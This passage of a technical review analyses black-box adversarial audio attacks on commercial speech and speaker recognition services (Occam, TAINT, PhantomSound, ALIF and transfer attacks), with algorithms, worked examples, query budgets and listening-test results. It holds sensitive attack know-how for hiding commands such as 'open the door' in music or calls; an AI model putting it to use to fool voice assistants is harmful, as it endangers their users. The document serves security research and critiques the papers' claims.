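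$$P \leftarrow (1 - c_c)P + \sqrt{c_c(2 - c_c)}\,\frac{z}{\sigma}, \qquad C_{ii} \leftarrow (1 - c_{cov})\,C_{ii} + c_{cov}\,P_i^2.$$

The constants $c_c$ and $c_{cov}$ control how quickly old steps lose influence. For example, suppose there are two samples, $P$ starts at (0, 0), both variances start at 1, $c_c$ is 0.5 and $c_{cov}$ is 0.2. The program then accepts a step with $z/\sigma$ = (0.2, 2), which mostly changes the second sample. $P$ becomes (0.17, 1.73), and the variances become 0.81 and 1.40. Later candidates will vary more in the second sample and less in the first.

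The simplified version's diagonal matrix records how much to vary each sample, but not whether two samples should rise or fall together. Zheng and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES suits audio better than differential evolution, another gradient-free method they tried, because it learns the dependencies between variables. This explanation is doubtful, because their simplified version can't learn dependencies between pairs of samples.

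### Dividing the waveform

CMA-ES applied to the whole waveform still has to test changes to all 80,000 samples in a single query. If the changes to the first word are good but those to the last word spoil the command, the program discards both.

Suppose the recording has eight parts, and a random change to any part has an independent 50% chance of spoiling the command. If the program changes all eight parts at once, the command survives one time in 256. If it changes one part per query, it can keep about four of the eight changes after eight queries. The parts of a real recording are not independent, but the example illustrates why smaller changes are easier to test.

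Cooperative co-evolution is a framework for dividing up a large optimisation problem in this way. Occam splits the audio samples into groups and improves one group at a time, while the others stay at the best values found so far. The service always receives a complete recording, because it couldn't judge a group by itself. A cycle runs as follows:

1. The program moves the recording towards the carrier by binary search, until the command is only just recognisable to the service.
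2. It divides the samples into groups.
3. It takes one group and uses CMA-ES to look for better values, with the rest of the recording fixed.
4. It puts the improved values into the recording straight away and moves on to the next group.
5. After the last group, it starts a new cycle.

Working on groups separately can also block progress. In the two-sample example, suppose the program is at (10, 0) and may change only one number at a time. If it lowers the first number, it loses the command, and if it raises the second, it moves further from the carrier. To reach (9, 2), it must change both in the same query. Samples that need to change together should therefore be in the same group, but the attacker doesn't know which ones they are.

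Zheng and colleagues let the program choose between four ways of forming groups:

| Grouping | How it assigns samples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Static | keeps a fixed division | preserves the order of the sound in time |
| Random | assigns them at random | gives any two related samples a chance to share a group |
| Minimum variance | puts samples with similar variances in $C$ together | keeps each group as uniform as possible |
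| Maximum variance | mixes samples with different variances | makes each group as varied as possible |

At the start of each cycle, the program picks one of these at random, with probabilities that depend on past results. A strategy's score $r_j$ is the relative reduction in distance it achieved in its last cycle, divided by the number of groups, and its probability is

$$\frac{e^{r_j}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}.$$

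As printed, this formula barely favours the successful strategy. Suppose static grouping has cut the distance by 8% with two groups and the other three strategies have achieved nothing. The scores are 0.04, 0, 0 and 0, so the program picks static grouping with a probability of 25.8% and each of the others with 24.7%.

The program adapts the number of groups more directly. It starts with one group, then runs short trials with half or twice as many, optimising only one group in each trial to save queries. If a trial makes better progress, the program switches to the new number. It keeps adapting during the attack because the relationships between samples also change as the recording turns from speech into altered music.

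### Results on five speech services

The main test used ten everyday commands, such as "call my wife", "open the door" and "turn on airplane mode". The carriers were soft and popular songs. Zheng and colleagues sent the audio over the line to the speech APIs of Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, with a budget of 30,000 queries per recording, or 10,000 on Google. They ran five other decision-only attacks for comparison. The table gives the average SNR for Occam, the boundary attack and the evolutionary attack, which uses CMA-ES without dividing the waveform:

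| Service | Occam | Boundary attack | Evolutionary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15.33 dB | 6.80 dB | 6.11 dB |
| Microsoft | 10.74 dB | 8.71 dB | 6.60 dB |
| Alibaba | 17.84 dB | 9.32 dB | 7.20 dB |
| Tencent | 16.70 dB | 11.03 dB | 9.14 dB |
| iFlytek | 11.22 dB | 6.78 dB | 6.50 dB |
| Average | 14.37 dB | 8.53 dB | 7.11 dB |

Occam had the highest SNR on all five services, but its lead over the boundary attack ranged from 2 dB on Microsoft to more than 8 dB on Google and Alibaba. On average, Occam's alterations had about a quarter as much power relative to the song as the boundary attack's, and about a fifth as much as the evolutionary attack's. The other three attacks had average SNRs between 6.17 and 6.37 dB.

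The evolutionary attack did worse than the boundary attack, which has no covariance matrix. Adapting the matrix was therefore not enough on audio, and most of Occam's advantage probably comes from dividing the waveform. The comparison doesn't show whether choosing the groups adaptively worked better than a fixed division would have.

It may also be somewhat unfair to the evolutionary attack. In the face recognition version, the program searches over a small image of 45 × 45 pixels in three colours and enlarges each step to 112 × 112 pixels, which reduces the number of variables from 37,632 to 6,075. Zheng and colleagues left this out because bilinear interpolation, the enlargement method, works in two directions and a waveform has only one. But drawing straight lines between widely spaced samples is a simple one-dimensional equivalent. It would have limited the alteration mostly to lower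 frequencies, so it might not have helped, but it would have been worth testing.

### Why every method scored 100%

The paper's abstract reports that Occam "achieves 100% success rates", and the paper compares this with the 54% it measured for Devil's Whisper. The 100% figure is correct, but it is almost no evidence of how good the search is, because all six decision-only attacks scored 10/10 on every service, including attacks whose alterations were more than five times as strong as Occam's.

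The attacks all have a success rate of 100% because each starts from audio that the service already transcribes as the command and rejects any change that loses it. An attacker who stopped after the first query would have the same success rate, but everyone would hear a synthetic voice say "open the door". Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the rate is always 100% for this reason and that an effective attack also needs a high SNR. The meaningful result is therefore the SNR of 14.37 dB.

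Devil's Whisper starts from the song, so its recordings can fail to reach the command. To compare the two success rates fairly, one would have to set a minimum SNR and count Occam recordings below it as failures. The individual figures for the main test aren't in the paper, but they are for a larger test, in which Occam hid 60 commands from Alibaba's service with 30,000 queries each. The average SNR was 17.27 dB. Counting the commands above various minimums gives:

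| Minimum SNR | Commands that reach it | Success rate by command |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 60 | 100% |
| 10 dB | 52 of 60 | 87% |
| 14 dB | 40 of 60 | 67% |
| 16 dB | 31 of 60 | 52% |

The signal-to-noise ratios range from 9.07 dB for "turn off the window" to 38.07 dB for "what time is it", where the alteration has about 1/6,400 of the carrier's power. Occam did best on Alibaba in the main test, so the shares would probably be lower on other services. Still, this test shows an advantage over Devil's Whisper, because the attacker didn't have to train a new substitute model to add commands.

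### Easier and harder targets

Zheng and colleagues also attacked a local copy of DeepSpeech, using only its transcripts. With songs as carriers, Occam reached an SNR of 12.86 dB after 100,000 queries. On the commercial services, it had reached a higher average SNR with less than a third as many queries. This may be because the commercial recognisers were better at picking out quiet speech under music, so they still returned the command when it was fainter. If so, this robustness, which customers want, also makes the services easier to attack with Occam.

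The DeepSpeech test also included speech carriers from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and Common Voice, with 200,000 queries each. Across all three kinds of carrier, Occam averaged 12.65 dB, the boundary attack 5.41 dB and the evolutionary attack 0.85 dB. At 0.85 dB, the alteration is nearly as powerful as the carrier.

Two attacks that use DeepSpeech's scores had higher SNRs, above 18 dB, but often failed to produce the command. Taori and colleagues' genetic algorithm worked on 3 of 30 recordings, and a later method based on estimated gradients worked on 19. These attacks start from the carrier, so if they run out of queries, they usually leave a quiet alteration that doesn't work, whereas Occam leaves one that works but may be loud.

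The SNR rises quickly over the first queries and then flattens out, so 30,000 queries give most of the improvement.

Untargeted attacks are much easier. After only 200 queries, Occam averaged about 32 dB on the five services, and the evolutionary attack averaged 31 dB. On iFlytek, the simple boundary attack beat Occam, by 42.66 to 40.46 dB. If any wrong transcript is acceptable, a search can find audio near the carrier that produces one without dividing the waveform.

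### What listeners heard

In the main listening test, 37 volunteers aged 19 to 24 judged successful recordings made with different attacks. For this test, the attackers made 200,000 queries instead of 30,000, so the recordings were probably cleaner than those that averaged 14.37 dB. The table shows the average responses over the five services. A listener counted as recognising a command if they identified more than half of its content.

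| Listeners' response | Occam | Devil's Whisper | Boundary attack | Evolutionary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal audio | 37.8% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 5.4% |
| Noise | 35.6% | 48.7% | 24.6% | 26.0% |
| Someone talking | 26.6% | 34.1% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| Recognised the command, one listen | 9.0% | 9.7% | 27.9% | 34.9% |
| Recognised the command, two listens | 14.8% | 13.7% | 34.1% | 40.9% |

Occam's audio sounded normal more often than that of any other attack, although more than 60% of responses still mentioned noise or talking. These are averages, and the results differed widely between services. Listeners heard talking in 14% of the recordings made for Alibaba and in 40% of those made for Microsoft. After two listens, they recognised 6% of the commands for Alibaba and 24% for Microsoft.

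The volunteers may have recognised more than an unsuspecting listener would. The same ten commands appeared in recordings from several attacks and services, so a volunteer who understood "turn off the light" once could listen for it in later recordings.

Occam and Devil's Whisper were about equally hard to understand, which is surprising given that Occam's alterations were about 5 dB weaker in the main test. A smaller study helps to explain this. Zheng and colleagues made Occam recordings at six levels of SNR, ten at each level, using the services of Alibaba and Tencent, and played them to 30 volunteers:

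| SNR | Sounded normal | Heard talking | Recognised the command, one listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 dB | 36.0% | 25.7% | 3.3% |
| 14 dB | 27.7% | 37.0% | 6.7% |
| 12 dB | 14.3% | 58.7% | 14.0% |
| 10 dB | 8.7% | 75.3% | 26.3% |
| 8 dB | 4.3% | 84.7% | 31.0% |
| 6 dB | 0.0% | 95.3% | 43.7% |

At an SNR of 10 dB, listeners recognised the command in about a quarter of the Occam recordings. Listeners recognised fewer than a tenth of the commands in the Devil's Whisper recordings, even though the average SNR was slightly lower, at 9.2 dB. The tests used different listeners and recordings, but the large gap suggests that Occam's alteration is considerably easier to understand at the same SNR.

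This makes sense because Occam starts from synthesised speech and gradually reduces it, so what remains can still sound like a voice, whereas Devil's Whisper starts from the song. SNR therefore exaggerates Occam's advantage over Devil's Whisper. It is more reliable for comparing Occam with the other decision-only attacks, which start from the same kind of speech.

### The same search against speaker recognition

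The same search can attack speaker recognition services, which return a decision about the speaker instead of a transcript. Zheng and colleagues start from a recording of the victim's voice, which an attacker might find in a public video, and move it towards another recording while the system still recognises the speaker as the victim. With 10,000 queries per target person, the average SNR was 14.31 dB on Microsoft's speaker identification, 13.25 dB on its speaker verification and 13.78 dB on Jingdong's verification service. Across these tests and an untargeted one, Occam averaged 14.07 dB, compared with 7.87 dB for the boundary attack. All the decision-only attacks again scored 10/10, because the search began with the victim's own voice. These tests would be difficult to repeat on the large providers now, because according to *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), Microsoft and Amazon had restricted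 access to their speaker recognition services by early 2025.

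## Getting by with fewer queries: TAINT, PhantomSound and ALIF

Occam's 30,000 queries per recording are slow and fairly expensive. *When Evil Calls* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 300,000 queries with a ten-second recording could cost up to $1,200 on Google's speech API, so 30,000 could cost up to about $120. Waiting time varies more between services. *PhantomSound* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google answered in 0.29 seconds on average, while Amazon Transcribe, which reads uploaded files from cloud storage, took 26 seconds. Sending one query at a time, Occam would need about two and a half hours on Google and nine days on Amazon. A provider might also notice thousands of nearly identical recordings.

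TAINT and PhantomSound reduce the number of queries needed for a targeted attack to about 1,500 by estimating gradients from transcripts alone. ALIF, an attack from 2024, uses a different method and needs about 35.

### Estimating a gradient from yes-or-no answers

The estimate starts from the smooth objective that Dong and colleagues found inefficient. For a direction $\theta$ of length 1, the objective $g(\theta)$ is the distance from the carrier at which the service starts to return the command. The weakest alteration that works lies in the direction where $g$ is smallest.

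*Sign-OPT*, a 2020 method for attacking image classifiers, avoids most of the binary searches that this objective normally needs, because a rough gradient requires only knowing whether each turn makes $g$ larger or smaller. The attacker turns the direction slightly at random, keeps the distance at its current value and sends one query. If the service still returns the command, the boundary is probably closer in the new direction, and the turn gets a score $s$ of −1. Otherwise it gets +1. For $Q$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_Q$, the estimate is

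$$\nabla g(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} s_q\, u_q,$$

and the attacker moves $\theta$ the opposite way.

Take the two-sample example from Occam, where the service returns "open the door" whenever the first number plus twice the second is at least 10. The binary search has stopped at (10, 0), so the direction is (1, 0) and the distance is 10. The attacker adds a tenth of each random direction to (1, 0) and stretches the result to length 10:

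| Random direction $u$ | Alteration tested | First number plus twice the second | Command returned? | $s \times u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (9.95, 1.00) | 11.9 | yes | (0, −1) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (9.97, −0.75) | 8.5 | no | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | (9.98, 0.65) | 11.3 | yes | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (9.97, 0.75) | 11.5 | yes | (−0.6, −0.8) |

The last column averages (0.2, −0.8). Subtracting this from (1, 0) gives (0.8, 0.8), and a new binary search in that direction finds the boundary near (3.3, 3.3). Four probes and one search have cut the distance from 10 to 4.7. The smallest possible distance is about 4.5.

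In 80,000 dimensions, the estimate is much rougher. If the boundary is locally flat, an average over 50 random directions typically has about 1/50 of its length along the true gradient, compared with 1/283 for a single random step. More probes improve the estimate, but each one requires another query.

### TAINT: attacking through a video call

Liu and colleagues call their attack TAINT, for Targeted Adversarial Voice over IP Network. The attacker joins an online meeting and plays adversarial audio into it. The audio may reach a service that transcribes the meeting or, through another participant's loudspeaker, a voice assistant in that participant's room.

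Liu and colleagues measured how calls change audio in Zoom, Microsoft Teams, Skype, Webex and Google Meet. The programs compress sound by discarding some of its detail, which can include part of the alteration, and their noise suppression can remove more of it. They also weaken low and high frequencies. Skype had a sharp drop between 1.8 and 2 kHz.

Some of the changes are random, because the compression adapts to the network and small differences in when data packets arrive affect the decoded sound. The same clip therefore comes out slightly different each time, and an alteration that only just works may fail the next time it is played.

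Existing attacks worked poorly under these conditions. Liu and colleagues made ten recordings with each of several methods and sent them through Zoom to a speech API. None of the recordings from CommanderSong, Devil's Whisper or Taori and colleagues' genetic algorithm worked. All ten of Occam's did, but at an SNR of 9.42 dB, compared with the 15.33 dB that Zheng and colleagues had reported for Google without a call. Liu and colleagues describe this as a 39% decrease, but it means the alteration had almost four times as much power relative to the carrier.

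TAINT sends its candidates through the call while it searches, so it keeps only changes that survive the compression. A band-pass filter restricts the changes to frequencies that calls transmit well. TAINT uses few random directions at first and more as it approaches the boundary, where it needs a better estimate.

Random changes in the call can still turn a yes into a no and put the wrong sign on a probe. Ordinary momentum, which Devil's Whisper used, loses much of its benefit when the gradients are this noisy. TAINT therefore uses a variant called STORM, which is meant to average out errors while allowing for the fact that the gradient itself changes as the recording moves. If $h_t$ is the newest estimate and $m_t$ the running one, the paper's formula simplifies to

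$$m_t = h_t + (1-\alpha)(m_{t-1} - h_{t-1}).$$

As printed, the formula doesn't smooth anything. If the first running estimate equals the first gradient estimate, the second bracket is zero at every step, and $m_t$ always equals $h_t$. The original STORM method recalculates the previous gradient estimate with the newest random sample, so that it shares much of its error with the current one. TAINT's program may do the same, but the formula leaves this step out.

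### What TAINT achieved

With at most 1,500 queries per recording, TAINT worked for all ten commands on all four speech APIs through each of the five call programs. The average SNR was 16.7 dB on Google, 14.4 dB on Microsoft, 13.4 dB on Amazon and 10.5 dB on IBM. As with Occam, the perfect success rate means little, because the search starts from a command that already works. The SNRs are more impressive, since TAINT reached 16.01 dB on Google through Zoom with a twentieth of Occam's queries.

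Some of that lead may come from the carriers. TAINT hides commands in sirens, aircraft noise and road noise, whereas Zheng and colleagues used songs. Its program searches several carriers for the position that best masks the command. A loud sound masks quieter sounds that are close to it in frequency and time. Sirens and aircraft noise were the most suitable, while typing and birdsong left too many gaps. The attacker therefore can't freely choose the carrier, although a siren in the background of a meeting may not seem suspicious.

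In the listening test, 95 people heard one recording for each call program. On average, about half of the responses described normal background noise, 30% intrusive noise and 20% someone talking. For each recording, at most one of the 95 listeners identified the words, even after hearing it several times. That is a much better result than Occam's, but it covers only five recordings, and 62% of the listeners were not native speakers of English. The responses also varied a lot between recordings, with 48% mentioning talking for the Skype recording.

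Liu and colleagues played the audio through a loudspeaker half a metre from Google Assistant, Microsoft Cortana or an Amazon Echo. Across the three assistants and five call programs, about 77% of the commands worked on the first play and 95% within three plays.

These tests used a quiet meeting. When someone was talking in the Zoom call, only one of ten commands worked on the first attempt, though all ten worked within ten attempts. The SNR was much lower, at 6.3 dB. When the researchers knew what the speaker would say, such as a greeting, and included those words in the search, nine of ten commands worked within three attempts. An attacker could realistically predict the words in the first few seconds of a meeting, but rarely after that.

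The recordings tolerated moderately bad connections. On Microsoft's speech API, all ten still worked at 0.8 megabits per second with 2% packet loss, but only five did at 0.4 megabits per second with 6% loss. For poor connections, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the call, which also meant they didn't have to play every candidate through a real call in real time. They tested this on two commands that had failed before, and both worked, after 1,071 and 1,257 queries.

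### PhantomSound: short sounds added to a live command

PhantomSound uses the victim's own voice as the carrier. The attacker records the victim giving a voice command, computes a short sound that changes how the command is transcribed, and plays that sound when the victim next gives the same command. The attack is intended for settings such as public places, where the attacker has only minutes to prepare.

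An image classifier labels a blend of a cat and a dog as one or the other, so an attack can search along the boundary between them. By contrast, when Guo and colleagues sent Google a mixture of the spoken commands "stop" and "backward", it returned no text. They concluded that each command occupies an isolated region, and that a search gets no guidance in the empty space between regions.

A single mixture is weak evidence for such a general claim, and the gaps differ between services. *PhantomSound* also reports that Amazon Transcribe returned some text for every recording, while Google's service was the most likely to return none. Moving in small steps still makes sense for services that do return no text.

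The program cuts speech into clips of 50 to 300 milliseconds and adds a random one to the recording, along with a little noise. If the new transcript is closer to the target, it keeps the clip and tries another. In the paper's example, "stop" becomes "stopwhat", "stalk what", "back what" and finally "backward". Ignoring spaces, these transcripts are 8, 7, 6, 3 and 0 character edits from the target. (The paper calls the clips phonemes, but its collection consists of 453 random cuts from recordings of single words, so many of them probably contain parts of two sounds.)

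Counting edits gives the attacker a score, whereas Occam would treat "back what" as no better than "stop". The score works best when speech that sounds a bit more like the target also produces text spelled more like it, but English spelling doesn't always follow sound.

The added clips may be loud, so the program then reduces their power using the same gradient estimate as TAINT. *Sign-OPT* makes a new estimate after each small step, while PhantomSound keeps stepping in the same direction until the attack stops working, and only then makes another estimate. If an estimate takes 50 queries and remains useful for five steps, PhantomSound averages ten estimation queries per step instead of 50, plus one query per step to check the transcript.

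### Which attacks needed 300 queries and which 1,500

In the untargeted tests, Guo and colleagues made 148 adversarial recordings with about 44,000 queries, or roughly 300 each. They counted even small changes in the transcript as successes, including "right" transcribed as "write", "yes" as "yeah" and, on Amazon, "yes" as "yes", perhaps because the punctuation or capital letters changed. Other results would matter to a user, such as "right" transcribed as "left" on IBM's service.

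The targeted attacks changed one word of a longer command:

| What the user says | Target transcript | Queries, by service |
|---|---|---|
| turn right | turn left | 1,128 to 1,895 |
| kitchen lights off | kitchen lights on | 857 to 1,754 |
| call mom | call 911 | 1,125 and 1,421; failed on Google and IBM |
| read my message | delete my message | 1,436 to 2,342 |

The average was about 1,500 queries, and the success rate of the targeted attack was 68%. Unlike Occam and TAINT, PhantomSound can fail outright, because it starts from the carrier and may never reach the target. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can't guarantee a result for every pair of commands or make large changes to long sentences. PhantomSound saves queries partly by aiming at targets that share most of their words with what the user says.

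Playing the sound over a live voice is harder still. The program computes the alteration for several delays at once so that the timing needn't be exact. This multiplies the number of queries needed for each gradient estimate and helped only partly, because the success rate still fell steadily as the delay grew. The researchers also played complete targeted recordings to four voice assistants, and 55 of 100 attempts worked. The rates were lower when they played only the added sound during the command. A sound computed for one man's voice also worked on other speakers, but in targeted attacks the success rate was above 50% for men and below 40% for women.

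Twenty volunteers listened to six of the sounds while pretending to speak to an assistant. Most heard them at close range, but fewer than half found them abnormal. Some thought they understood words but were wrong. The attack's main advantage over a hidden recording is that a real person is speaking, so an assistant that checks for a live voice will detect one.

### Where the savings of 93.1% and 65.5% come from

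According to its abstract, *PhantomSound* cuts the cost of untargeted attacks by 93.1% and of targeted attacks by 65.5%. Both reductions are in money, not queries, and are relative to Devil's Whisper.

Devil's Whisper sent 625 minutes of audio to train a substitute for ten commands, or 62.5 minutes per command. Guo and colleagues add ten minutes for testing the adversarial audio and multiply the total by Google's price of $0.024 per minute:

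| Attack | Audio sent per command | Cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Whisper | 72.5 minutes | $1.74 | |
| PhantomSound, targeted | 25 minutes | $0.60 | 65.5% |
| PhantomSound, untargeted | 5 minutes | $0.12 | 93.1% |

The 93.1% saving comes from comparing an untargeted attack with a targeted one, so much of it is due to solving an easier problem. The 65.5% saving is a fairer comparison, but it assumes 1,500 queries of one second each, while the accompanying text mentions about 2,000, which would reduce the saving to 54%. The 65.5% figure also leaves out failed attempts. The amounts are so small that the time saved is probably worth more to an attacker than the money.

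The paper also claims to need 95% fewer queries than Occam, 1,500 rather than 30,000, but Occam can hide a command in an unrelated song.

### ALIF: distorting speech inside a synthesiser

*ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a speech synthesiser pronounce a command so badly that people shouldn't understand it, while the recogniser still recognises it. The attack, named after its adversarial linguistic features, doesn't alter a waveform. It has the same goal as Abdullah and colleagues' hidden voice attack, and neither disguises the command as a song or another sentence.

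The synthesiser is Tacotron 2. Its encoder turns each letter of the text into a list of numbers, called linguistic features, that represent how the letter should sound in context. A decoder turns these into a mel spectrogram, which gives the energy in each frequency band over time, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform. ALIF changes the linguistic features before they reach the decoder.

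Let $E$ be the features of the command, $D$ the decoder and $\delta$ the change. The attack minimises

$$L(\delta) = -\,\text{MSE}\big(\text{Blur}(D(E+\delta)),\, D(E)\big) + L_{\text{gate}}.$$

The mean squared error (MSE) has a minus sign, so the program tries to make the distorted spectrogram as different as possible from the normal one. The second term, $L_{\text{gate}}$, keeps the length of the speech similar. The blurring step weakens some low frequencies and adds noise to the spectrogram. A cap on $\delta$ keeps the features from moving too far, and the program queries the target to check that it still returns the command.

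Because ALIF tries to make the alteration large rather than small, it has no meaningful SNR to compare with Occam's.

### Does it reach the decision boundary sooner?

Cheng and colleagues explain the reduction in queries with the dimpled manifold model, a theory of adversarial examples that Shamir and colleagues proposed in 2021. According to this theory, real data such as speech lies near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw input. During training, a network's decision boundary first settles along this surface and then bends slightly around individual examples, forming shallow dimples.

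On this view, an attacker who changes audio samples alters the network's internal representation only indirectly, and wastes many queries on changes with little effect. A synthesiser turns text into sound and a recogniser does the reverse, so the synthesiser's linguistic features describe sounds in much the same terms as the recogniser uses to identify them. Cheng and colleagues infer that changing these features directly shifts where the speech falls relative to the recogniser's decision boundary. They also expect this to let an attacker keep the speech further from the boundary, so that an update to the recogniser is less likely to undo the attack.

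The features are a smaller space to search. If a synthesiser used 500 numbers per character, "open the door" would need 6,500, compared with 32,000 samples for two seconds of audio. But the paper's experiments don't locate the boundary of any commercial recogniser, and a synthesiser's representation of letters may not match a recogniser's representation of sounds.

A simpler explanation for most of the savings is that ALIF computes its gradients on a synthesiser the attacker runs locally, which takes no queries. The attacker queries the target only to check that the command still works, as Devil's Whisper did with audio crafted on local models. The researchers could have tested the theory by distorting the spectrogram directly, with the same number of queries, and comparing the results.

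### How many queries ALIF needs

The online version of ALIF takes up to 50 gradient steps and sends a query whenever the distortion has increased. It was tested with 12 commands and sentences on each of four services (Amazon, Microsoft Azure, iFlytek and Tencent), for 48 cases in total. With the best of seven settings, it succeeded in 46 cases (95.8%). The average success rate over all settings was about 91%.

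Each ALIF attempt took about 35 queries, and Cheng and colleagues report a 97.7% saving over the 1,500 for Devil's Whisper. This overstates the saving, because they made ten attempts for each command and kept the best, which comes to about 350 queries. The 1,500 queries for Devil's Whisper covered ten commands, or 150 each, not counting any used to craft the audio. ALIF may therefore not use fewer queries per command. It does send much less audio, because each query contains one short command instead of 25 seconds of speech.

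The offline version sends only one query per attempt, after the last step, so it can't use the service's response to adjust the distortion. About a third of the commands still worked. Evidently, the right kind of distortion can fool a service even without feedback from it.

For attacks played over the air, ALIF replaces gradient descent with the particle swarm search that TSMAE also uses. It tests each candidate with and without added white noise, on the assumption that one that works despite the noise will also work through a loudspeaker. This takes 400 queries per recording. At 15 centimetres from the microphone, 81% of the commands worked on the four services in at least one of three plays. On voice assistants, with up to ten plays, the success rate with the best settings was 80% on an Amazon Echo and 58% on Cortana.

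Cheng and colleagues couldn't produce good recordings for Google. They suspected that this was related to how its service handled noise, so they added noise to 200 ordinary sentences and sent them to five services. The noise caused the most additional errors in Google's service, while Amazon's, the easiest to attack, was fairly robust. This fits the explanation suggested by Occam's results on DeepSpeech, that more robust recognisers are easier to attack in this way.

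### Whether people understand ALIF's speech

Twenty volunteers rated 32 recordings from 0 (completely incomprehensible) to 4 (completely understandable) and typed what they heard. The average rating was 1.0, and the word error rate was 80%. The five native English speakers gave an average rating of 1.7 and had a word error rate of 55%. They got roughly, but not quite, half of the words right, which is often enough to guess a short command.

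The conference's reviewers were even less convinced. In their published comments, they called the listening test insufficient, and several said they found the samples "easily intelligible". This is the trade-off for ALIF's low query count. The recording contains only the command, so there is no music or noise to cover what remains of the words.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put the strange-sounding audio in an online video, where viewers would blame the stuttering on a bad connection while the automatic subtitles showed offensive text. Ten of 21 recordings made for the speech APIs of Microsoft and iFlytek also worked on those companies' subtitling products.

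### Testing the recordings three months later

On 1 October 2022, Cheng and colleagues selected 50 to 100 working recordings for each service, and sent them again the following January. The success rates here are by recording:

| Service | 1 October 2022 | 1 January 2023 | 16 January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 91.53% | 91.53% |
| Tencent | 100% | 94.12% | 94.12% |
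| iFlytek | 100% | 74.03% | 74.03% |

Tests on 6 and 11 January gave the same figures. Most of the recordings kept working, which is useful to an attacker who wants to prepare audio in advance.

It is less certain that ALIF withstands updates better than other attacks. The researchers didn't send older kinds of adversarial audio to the same services over the same period, and they couldn't see when the providers changed their recognisers. Amazon's perfect score could mean that the attack survived an update or that Amazon made no update. The identical figures throughout January suggest that nothing relevant changed in those two weeks. Something evidently did change on iFlytek, where a quarter of the recordings failed.

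### Decision-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

New decision-only attacks on cloud speech recognition seem to have become rare. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, still cites Occam, from 2021, for decision-only attacks on cloud APIs.

*Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, 2026) presents GATAS, a method for testing recognisers and the closest recent relative of ALIF. Like ALIF, it searches inside a speech synthesiser and needs no gradients from the target, but it has the opposite aim of producing speech that sounds natural to people and confuses the recogniser. It blends the synthesiser's internal representations of phonemes and looks for a compromise between a large change in the transcript's meaning and good sound quality. Wilbrand Peña reports a 98% success rate and less distortion than the attacks used for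 comparison. The success rate isn't comparable with ALIF's 95.8% because GATAS is untargeted. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) also alters speech features and resynthesises the audio, but it computes the changes on a surrogate without querying the target.

Work on images has pushed targeted attacks below 1,000 queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) points out that boundary-following methods waste many queries when the starting image is very different from the original. Its attack, TEA, uses the edges in the images to reduce this difference faster. Occam and TAINT have a similar problem, since a synthesised command has little in common with a song or a siren. However, a waveform has no obvious counterpart to the edges in an image.

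*MixedTruth* (2026) tests HopSkipJump, another attack that estimates gradients from decisions, on a synthetic-speech detector. With 100 queries, nearly every recording got the label the attacker wanted, but 0.13% also met the study's audio requirements, which included keeping the words and the speaker's voice recognisable. With 5,000 queries, 9.75% did. The detector has only a handful of possible labels, so getting the wanted one is far easier than making a recogniser output a chosen sentence. Even in this easier task, preserving the sound took most of the queries.

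## Attacking without any queries: NI-Occam, KENKU and ZQ-Attack

ALIF needs about 35 queries per attempt, but some attackers can't query their target at all. The dissident in the Kenansville paper has no access to the government's recogniser, and Apple's Siri has no public speech API. These attackers have to prepare the audio offline and only find out during the attack whether it works.

Attackers who can't query the target can still download good recognisers and compute gradients on them, have a speech synthesiser read the command aloud, and calculate the acoustic features that many recognisers use, since the formulas are public. Whether the finished audio works on the target then depends entirely on transfer.

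### Why transfer looked weak

In early tests, adversarial audio transferred poorly between speech recognisers. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues report in their overview that audio made with gradient attacks almost never transferred, even between two identically trained copies of a recogniser. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) also found only limited transfer between DeepSpeech and a newer recogniser with a different architecture. Wu and colleagues, who developed KENKU, tested ten commands on each of five commercial services, using audio that Carlini and Wagner's white-box method had tuned to DeepSpeech. None of them worked.

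Transferring a targeted attack is difficult partly because every word of the transcript has to be right, whereas an attack on an image classifier has to produce only one chosen label. "Open the door" has 13 characters, counting the spaces. If each character independently had a 90% chance of transferring to another recogniser, the whole command would transfer only about 25% of the time, since $0.9^{13} \approx 0.25$.

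Researchers disagreed about the rest of the explanation. Such attacks transfer well in some other fields but not in speech, and Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues ran extensive experiments to identify the factors that prevent transfer (*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, ICLR 2022).

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests that the adversarial audio in the negative experiments was too specific to DeepSpeech, and that robust adversarial features may matter more for transfer than similarity between recognisers. It cites the example of CommanderSong, whose developers added random noise while computing the songs that transferred from Kaldi to iFlytek.

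### Recognisers that learn the same features

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, point out that the negative results came from older recognisers. They tested newer ones that use self-supervised learning. Developers first train such a recogniser on a large amount of untranscribed speech, for example by having it predict hidden stretches of a recording from the rest, and then fine-tune it on transcribed speech.

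The researchers took 85 short audiobook recordings and gave each a wrong target sentence of similar length. They computed the alterations on two pretrained recognisers at once, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, and used a third, Data2Vec, to decide which version to keep. The average SNR was 30 dB, so the alterations had only a thousandth of the carrier's power. They then tried the audio on 12 other recognisers:

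| Recognisers | Share of the target's words in the transcript |
|---|---|
| Six pretrained on the same kind of speech as the surrogates | 50% to 81% |
| Two pretrained wholly or partly on other speech | 20% and 22% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6% to 8% |

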